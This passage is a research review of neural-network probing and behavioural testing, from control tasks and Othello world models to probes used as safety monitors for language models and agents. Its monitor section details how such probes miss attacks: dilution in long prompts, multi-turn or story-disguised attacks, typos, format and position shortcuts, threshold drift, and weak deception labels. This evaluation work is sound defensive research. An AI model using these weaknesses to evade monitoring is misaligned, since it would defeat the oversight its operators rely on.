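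The control task itself assumes that activations hold nothing useful for predicting random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe predicted random parts of speech with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely by itself.

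Researchers still use the controls, although ELMo is now a historical model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, with random parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

Recent work has also adapted the 2019 control, which tests for reliance on word identity, to settings where another shortcut is the main concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same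 random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether the network acts on it

A selective probe can still detect information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the networks for tense. In one typical design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on networks trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

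Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance, and they were almost the same whether or not tense could have helped.

A network might retain tense only because it needs to know which verb it is reading. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial test that rules this out. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c".

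These experiments show that a probe would score about the same whether or not the language models used tense, but not that the models ignore tense in ordinary text. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if a probe is capable of finding the information, a negative result can mean more than a positive one, since a network can't rely on information it doesn't have.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property, and then altered the activations with a projection P chosen so that

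WPh = 0

for every h. This deletes the directions that the probe relied on and leaves the others alone. They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until a probe did no better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's last step, which predicts words. Deleting anything may do damage, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions.

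Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The score is so high because it could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
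| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, yet BERT predicted words slightly better when information about those boundaries was removed. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy (0.085), though six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well.

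The evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' further conclusion that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. Removing these relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When they supplied the correct relations again and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

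The results also depend on the task. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, deleting phrase boundaries hurt its predictions slightly more than deleting random directions. Deleting grammatical relations and deleting random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%, so by the researchers' own rule, the result is no evidence that BERT uses those relations. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in layers before the one where the researchers deleted them.

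Neuroscientists had long combined decoding with causal methods, such as brain stimulation and studies of neurological patients. Ivanova and colleagues note that researchers can intervene more precisely in an artificial network than in a brain, but warn that an intervention may not show where a network processes something. Deleting information about parts of speech from an early layer would hurt a model even if it only processed that information several layers later. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue for studying behaviour, representations and physical mechanisms together, since even a complete map of a tiny worm's neurons and their connections did not explain the worm's behaviour.

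### Chess and Hex

Board games suit this research because their rules are exact and experts have already named many useful concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network for concepts ranging from the number of pawns to threats of checkmate. They took many of the definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the board positions from human games.

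Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit accidental patterns. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, which pushed most of them to zero. They also trained comparison probes on the raw board and on random target values. For concepts with a numerical value c, they scored the probe's predictions ĉ by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing the average gives 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer of the trained network. Some other concepts, such as threats, were easiest to decode from early layers and then became less accessible. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed them.

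In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because a separate search plays it out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for more of the exchange. A probe may therefore score low because the network evaluates positions differently from Stockfish, even if the network contains the concept.

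McGrath and colleagues inferred from the probes for checkmate threats that the network looks at least one move ahead, but they acknowledge that probes measure only correlation and might detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Intervening is also awkward in chess, because changing one concept can change others. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

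In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They took probes and behavioural tests explicitly from language research, but had to change the control task because Hex has no words. They kept the real labels and consistently scrambled each board's cells, so that the patterns meant nothing in the game. This changes what selectivity measures. Hewitt and Liang's control measures how much a probe can memorise, while a low score on scrambled boards may partly mean that the network handles such strange positions badly.

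The behavioural tests used boards on which the program could win only by completing a particular pattern. By the end of training, it did so for all the helpful patterns. The program encoded the patterns and played as if it recognised them, but Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the encoding caused the play.

### Othello: editing the board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran that causal test in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs and capture each other's by surrounding them. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of random games. The training data included neither the rules nor the board, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

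Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, only slightly better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the model used this representation, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the model predicted the moves legal on the edited board. Compared with those moves, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. For boards that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling positions from its training.

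The conclusion about nonlinearity lasted less than a year. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for one of the mover's own discs and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

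colour = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. The linear probes failed because the researchers chose labels that didn't match the simpler ones the network used. Researchers who apply a probe to a new kind of network face the same risk, since familiar human categories may be wrong for it.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They also found that this representation did not fully explain the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the model may have had more than one way of finding moves.

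This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe score, but it depends on the rules of Othello, which let a researcher calculate exactly which moves are legal on an edited board. Researchers have no equally exact way to determine how a chatbot's next sentence should change after an edit.

### Knowing the answer and playing another move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) later studied whether the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, looks ahead without the search that normally assists it. A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the player's best next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

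They backed this up with activation patching. They made a small change to a puzzle that altered the best move, then copied the network's activations for one square from a run on the changed board into a run on the original. Copying the activations for the square where the player's later move would land had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding two squares that were bound to matter, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

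Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so their results show that Leela sometimes looks ahead but not how often. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could decode the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected its choice of move.

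In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined chess puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They applied Leela's output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move. Some of the correct moves led to immediate checkmate.

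The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Probes could decode the later moves, and disrupting the representations of those moves lowered the probability of the correct first move. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network can therefore encode information that is simple to decode and affects its output, but the final output may still go against that information.

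## Probes as safety monitors for language models and agents

Alain and Bengio probed an image network to describe it, and a probe's errors had no further consequences. Developers now also use probes to monitor language models while people are using them. These probes flag activations that resemble those from an attack, a lie or some other danger. They add little to the running cost because the model has already computed the activations, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar size could double it. Google has put such probes into Gemini, and Anthropic uses them to screen material that its agents read.

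A monitor can be useful even if the model never acts on the information that the probe detects. But it relies on three premises that mattered less when probes only described networks:

- the training labels isolate the target property, so that harmful and harmless examples don't also differ in some easier way;
- the threshold for an alarm carries over to new traffic;
- the length and format of the input don't affect the verdict.

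### Ranking cases and raising alarms

A probe gives each case a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An operator cares about the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful case and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen harmless one, then

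AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

As Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Not needing a threshold makes it easier to compare probes, but a probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose a probe scores every harmful case above 95 of 100 harmless cases and below the other five. Its AUROC is 0.95, but an operator who can tolerate only four false alarms per hundred harmless cases will catch none of the harmful ones.

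*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe used to predict whether an agent that had just read an attacker's planted instructions would carry them out. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

### Short prompts and very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. It then tested them on prompts near Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.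 The team made the long harmful prompts by inserting harmful requests into large collections of ordinary code.

The simplest probe gives each of the n tokens a score, w·xⱼ, and averages them:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Averaging a probe's scores over every token in a prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt whose average is above 0. It would flag the request in a 500-token prompt, where the average is +0.2, but miss it in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is −0.999.

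| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights ("attention") | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

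Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents dilution, but it also makes an accidental high score more likely in a prompt of a million tokens. Some versions of this design handled the problem well, while the one in the table flagged most harmless long prompts. Further experiments used a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. It did nearly as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them.

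The new designs did not handle every change of input. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. These figures also depend on the threshold, which the team chose on separate data to minimise a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the monitor. A developer who weighted these errors differently would get different miss rates from the same probe.

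The team also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case had a slightly lower error than Flash.

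### Shortcuts through format and position

Probes for evaluation awareness are meant to detect whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Showing that the model then behaves differently requires separate behavioural evidence. Researchers had often trained these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose because many benchmark questions are multiple-choice.

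In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from user messages of matching length. To separate purpose from layout, she then had another language model rewrite the user messages in benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions, without mentioning a test. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. It labelled almost none as tests when the messages were made formal and academic in tone but kept their free layout, which shows that it had learned to recognise the layout.

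To correct this, Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, including user messages in both original and benchmark forms. The share of reformatted user messages labelled as tests fell to 7.2%, and the share of conversational test prompts recognised as tests rose from 0% to 100%.

This shows that balanced training data can remove a known shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that the new probe detects testing in general. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither probe labelled any of 920 test prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests.

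Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar shortcut in probes that screen what an agent reads. They ran agents based on six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual evaluation tests how well a probe distinguishes moments when the agent has just read planted instructions from other moments in the same attacked runs. Standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 on this evaluation.

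Planted text tends to arrive at predictable points and lengthens what the agent reads. A classifier given only seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same point in a run of the same task without the planted text. The standard probes' median AUROC fell to 0.87. Kale and Vishwanath also tested harmless notices in the attacker's formatting.

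The repair added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples. The table gives medians over the six models. "Familiar" applications appeared in training, but with different tasks. The first three rows of results cover the probes' ranking and default threshold.

| | Familiar applications, standard → repaired | New applications, standard → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against clean twins | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
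| Clean twins flagged | 80% → 17% | 70% → 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% → 11% | 94% → 10% |
| Successful attacks caught, strict threshold | 79% → 95% | 80% → 82% |

For the last row, Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counted only attacks that had fooled the agent. Most of the gain from 79% to 95% came from changing how they fitted the classifier, which alone raised detection to 91% on the old training data. The new data mainly reduced false alarms. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 for the repaired one. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours instead of 21.

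Better ranking did not always mean better detection. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the repaired probe only 74%. The threshold was strict enough to exceed most of the clean twins' scores anyway, so the shortcut did little harm. A simple text filter trained on the same improved data also caught 87% with a threshold set this way, but only 38% when the threshold came from the training applications. The second premise can therefore fail even when a classifier ranks the new cases well.

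### New datasets and ordinary typing errors

Finding a shortcut like the position in a conversation requires someone to suspect it. A broader check is to hold out an entire dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this to probes for malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. For each dataset Dᵢ, the researcher trains the probe on all the others and tests it on Dᵢ:

scoreᵢ = metric(f trained without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

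A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. Its AUROC was 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that a text came from a collection of Enron emails was enough to label it correctly. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy.

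David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.998 (standard deviation 0.0001) across random parts of the data, but it averaged 0.814 (standard deviation 0.164) across the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. For five probe designs, accuracy across all 29 datasets had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points. Every design flagged more than 97% of one set of harmless conversations about using software tools.

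The small error bar from splitting the data at random measures how much results would vary on new prompts from the same sources. For a claim about prompts from a new source, the independent cases are the datasets, like speakers in a speech recognition test, and there are only 29. Leave-one-dataset-out testing may underestimate how well a probe would work for a company that already has labelled examples of its own traffic. Because David and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, low accuracy could also mean either that the probe ranked the prompts badly or only that its scores had shifted.

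Small changes to prompts from a familiar source can also reduce a probe's detection rate. David and colleagues added a few ordinary typing errors to each prompt, changing 3.3 characters on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The probe read the activations at the end of the user's message, and several errors were close to that point. When the researchers added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and trained the probe to read from the end of that passage, the drop in detection rate shrank to 0.6 percentage points.

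Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point. But when every second word contained a typo, one design that averaged over the message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the linear probe. A design that is robust to one kind of variation may be less robust to another, so evaluators need to test the kinds they expect in use.

### Deception probes and their controls

Deception is harder because researchers can't always be sure their labels are right. In an influential 2025 design from Apollo Research, which Bajwa and Poesio reuse, the model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then the start of a true statement that is the same in both cases. The probe trains only on the activations for the statement, so it can't just detect the word "deceptive" in the instruction. But the instruction still influences those activations, so the probe may learn to detect a suspicious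 instruction instead of an intention to deceive.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Apollo's probes transferred well to new cases of strategic deception, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. It also identifies a related ambiguity in probes for truth. If every training example comes from a setting where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the expected one, so the data can't show whether the probe has learned to detect true answers or expected ones.

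von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most did fairly well at separating these answers from the models' normal, truthful ones. But the character's instruction accompanied only the false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the same instruction, one of Apollo's probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama 3.3 70B, which is below chance.

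They then built tests in which the false answer was the more likely one, matched a character's private belief, or obeyed an instruction that the true answer broke. In the last test, for example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". Almost all the earlier probes scored far below chance on this test, so they were rating obedient answers above true ones. When the training data also included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, the resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests and 0.976 with matching character instructions.

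The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data around those shortcuts. The result with character instructions is better evidence, because the training data included no such characters. More shortcuts probably remain, because an earlier probe on another model, Gemma 4, passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with matching character instructions.

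It is also debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer can mislead users whatever caused it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be following a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model told to act as a liar may be playing a part. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

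In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on separate tasks. Models trained for this purpose in earlier research often did not believe the opposite of what they said, so both good and bad results from them are hard to interpret. Cooney and Africa conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

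A single probe may also not be enough to detect every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which types of deception concern them and use probes that match.

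### False alarms over a whole task

A monitor for an agent may check every step of a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The chance of at least one false alarm then grows with every step. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, a harmless trajectory of 100 steps has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of raising an alarm. If one trajectory in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches it, the monitor also flags about 633 harmless ones, which the operator has to deal with.

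Errors in a real trajectory are probably not independent. An agent doing harmless security work might set off the monitor repeatedly, while one that books flights might never do so. Without the assumption of independence, as Gao notes, the chance of at least one error in a trajectory can be anywhere from the rate for one step to that rate multiplied by the number of steps, capped at 100%. For 100 steps at 1%, the range is 1% to 100%, so the rate per step barely constrains the rate per task.

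It is safer to measure false alarms on whole trajectories. The evaluator takes the highest score from each of m harmless trajectories and sets the threshold at the highest of these. If the trajectories are independent and resemble those in use, the true false-alarm rate will be at most α, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 independent harmless trajectories, and guaranteeing at most 1% requires 299. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate, and therefore set no threshold.

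A threshold may not carry over to new tasks even when there is enough data to set it. In the AgentDojo test, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, but they produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so the figures don't apply directly to an agent that tries once. The test also covered only one small model and one type of attack.

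Probes did help on a simpler task, a benchmark of single prompts about high-stakes situations. A monitor that used only the text caught 38% of these prompts at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%.

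## Behavioural checklists: from software testing to machine learning

A probe needs access to a network's activations, which people who use a model through an online service usually can't see. Software engineers often work under a similar restriction in black-box, or behavioural, testing, where they choose inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. Language researchers borrowed this approach to build behavioural checklists, sets of small tests that each target one capability and state the expected behaviour in advance.

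### Testing without a right answer

Most software tests compare a program's output with a known right answer. A test oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. For example, if a program finds a route through a large network, it is easy to check that the route exists but hard to check that it is the shortest.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking a relation between two outputs instead. Let P(x, y) be the distance that the program reports from x to y. If every link can be used in both directions and has the same length each way, then

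P(x, y) = P(y, x)

If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, even though the tester doesn't know the correct distance. This relation would fail on a map with one-way streets, even for a correct program. There the tester could use another of their relations. If the reported route passes through v, then P(x, v) + P(v, y) should equal P(x, y), whether or not the streets are one-way.

A metamorphic relation has the general form

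R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

which means that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs should be related in a certain way too. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that a violation may reveal a fault in the program or only a relation that doesn't apply to that input. Passing is weak evidence as well, since a program that reported a distance of 7 for every route would satisfy P(x, y) = P(y, x). The method is still useful enough that Meta, NASA and Google have all adopted it, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

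### The CheckList grid

In the papers that Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed, evaluations typically gave no concrete examples of a model's behaviour and no analysis of its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offered CheckList, a more systematic way to find errors, and won the best overall paper award at that year's ACL conference.

CheckList arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, handling typos and tracking who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test, two of which come from metamorphic testing. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a text x a label f(x) and a positivity score s(x), and T(x) is an altered version of x.

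A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs x with known answers y, and the model f passes a case if f(x) = y. The tester might write the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and fill it from word lists to get sentences such as "I didn't love the food", all of which a sentiment classifier should label negative. Google's commercial classifier got 76.4% of these wrong.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction, so f(T(x)) should equal f(x), where f is the model and T is the change. One such test replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly there. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

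A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a particular way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, so they required

s(T(x)) ≤ s(x) + 0.1

Neither of these last two types needs labelled data, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on ordinary airline tweets. They tested three commercial systems in late 2019, along with research models including RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews.

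| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (should not be negative) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (should not be negative) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

The figures are failure rates. Microsoft's team had already tested its system extensively, with its own sets of examples for negation and other problems. In a session of about five hours, the team used CheckList to think of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many faults it had not known about.

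Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The templates increased the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but helped people find few additional faults worth fixing, so most of the benefit seems to have come from telling people what to look for. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could be due to chance.

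A failed test shows that a model lacks a capability only if the correct behaviour can be specified, the template sentences represent naturally occurring cases, and nothing else caused the failure. Passing is weak evidence of the capability unless the model's developers have also kept the tests out of its training data.

Even the original experiments cast some doubt on these premises. RoBERTa failed 81.8% of a set of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels, so the failures need not mean that it misunderstood the words. The other research model, BERT, was 91.5% accurate on film-review sentences containing negation, yet it failed 84.8% of sentences like the one about the plane. Ribeiro and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the templates isolate the ability better, but the gap also shows that a failure rate on templates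 can poorly predict performance on ordinary reviews.

The expected behaviour also depends on the task. Changing a place name should not change the sentiment of a tweet, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions makes them no longer duplicates. The same edit is therefore an invariance test for a sentiment classifier and a directional test for a duplicate-question classifier.

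### HateCheck and the choice of clear cases

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a checklist for classifiers that detect hate speech. They drew 59 candidate functions to test from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, partly because they wanted only cases with a clear answer. They left out humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful depends on people's values.

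Ten trained annotators then checked the cases, with five labelling each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases, and Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with every case from the same templates. HateCheck's labels are strongly supported as a result, but it leaves out disputed cases that a moderator still has to judge.

Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. Including both matters because a classifier can pass one kind for the wrong reason. The table shows the accuracy of two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

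| Test case | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja's score of 96.2% is weak evidence that it handles negation, because it labelled very little as hateful. Perspective caught nearly all the plainly hateful statements but also flagged statements objecting to hatred.

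A failed test does not show what caused the failure either. Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT models of the same design on different collections of tweets, and the models had different weaknesses. One correctly classified 37.1% of the template cases about disabled people, and the other 71.0%. The difference points to the training data, so a developer might be able to correct the fault without redesigning the model.

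Extending the suite to other languages takes more than translating its templates. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The misspelling tests also needed adapting for Arabic and Mandarin script.

### Training on the checklist

A developer who uses a checklist to find a model's faults may be tempted to train the model on the failed cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied the effects of such training in *Checking HATECHECK*. They trained BERT models on tweets and then on part of HateCheck, each time holding out one function, one targeted group or one class of related functions.

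Accuracy improved on the held-out functions and even more on the held-out groups. The groups were an easy case because HateCheck uses the same templates for all of them and changes only the group's name. When Luz de Araujo and Roth held out a whole class of tests, such as all those for negation, accuracy fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant. The models had mostly learned to handle tests similar to those they were trained on.

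Their scores on ordinary tweets fell significantly. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship in widely spaced letters ("i w a n t ..."). The model gave the correct label a probability of 98.46% before the extra training and 1.39% afterwards. Every HateCheck text with added spaces is hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

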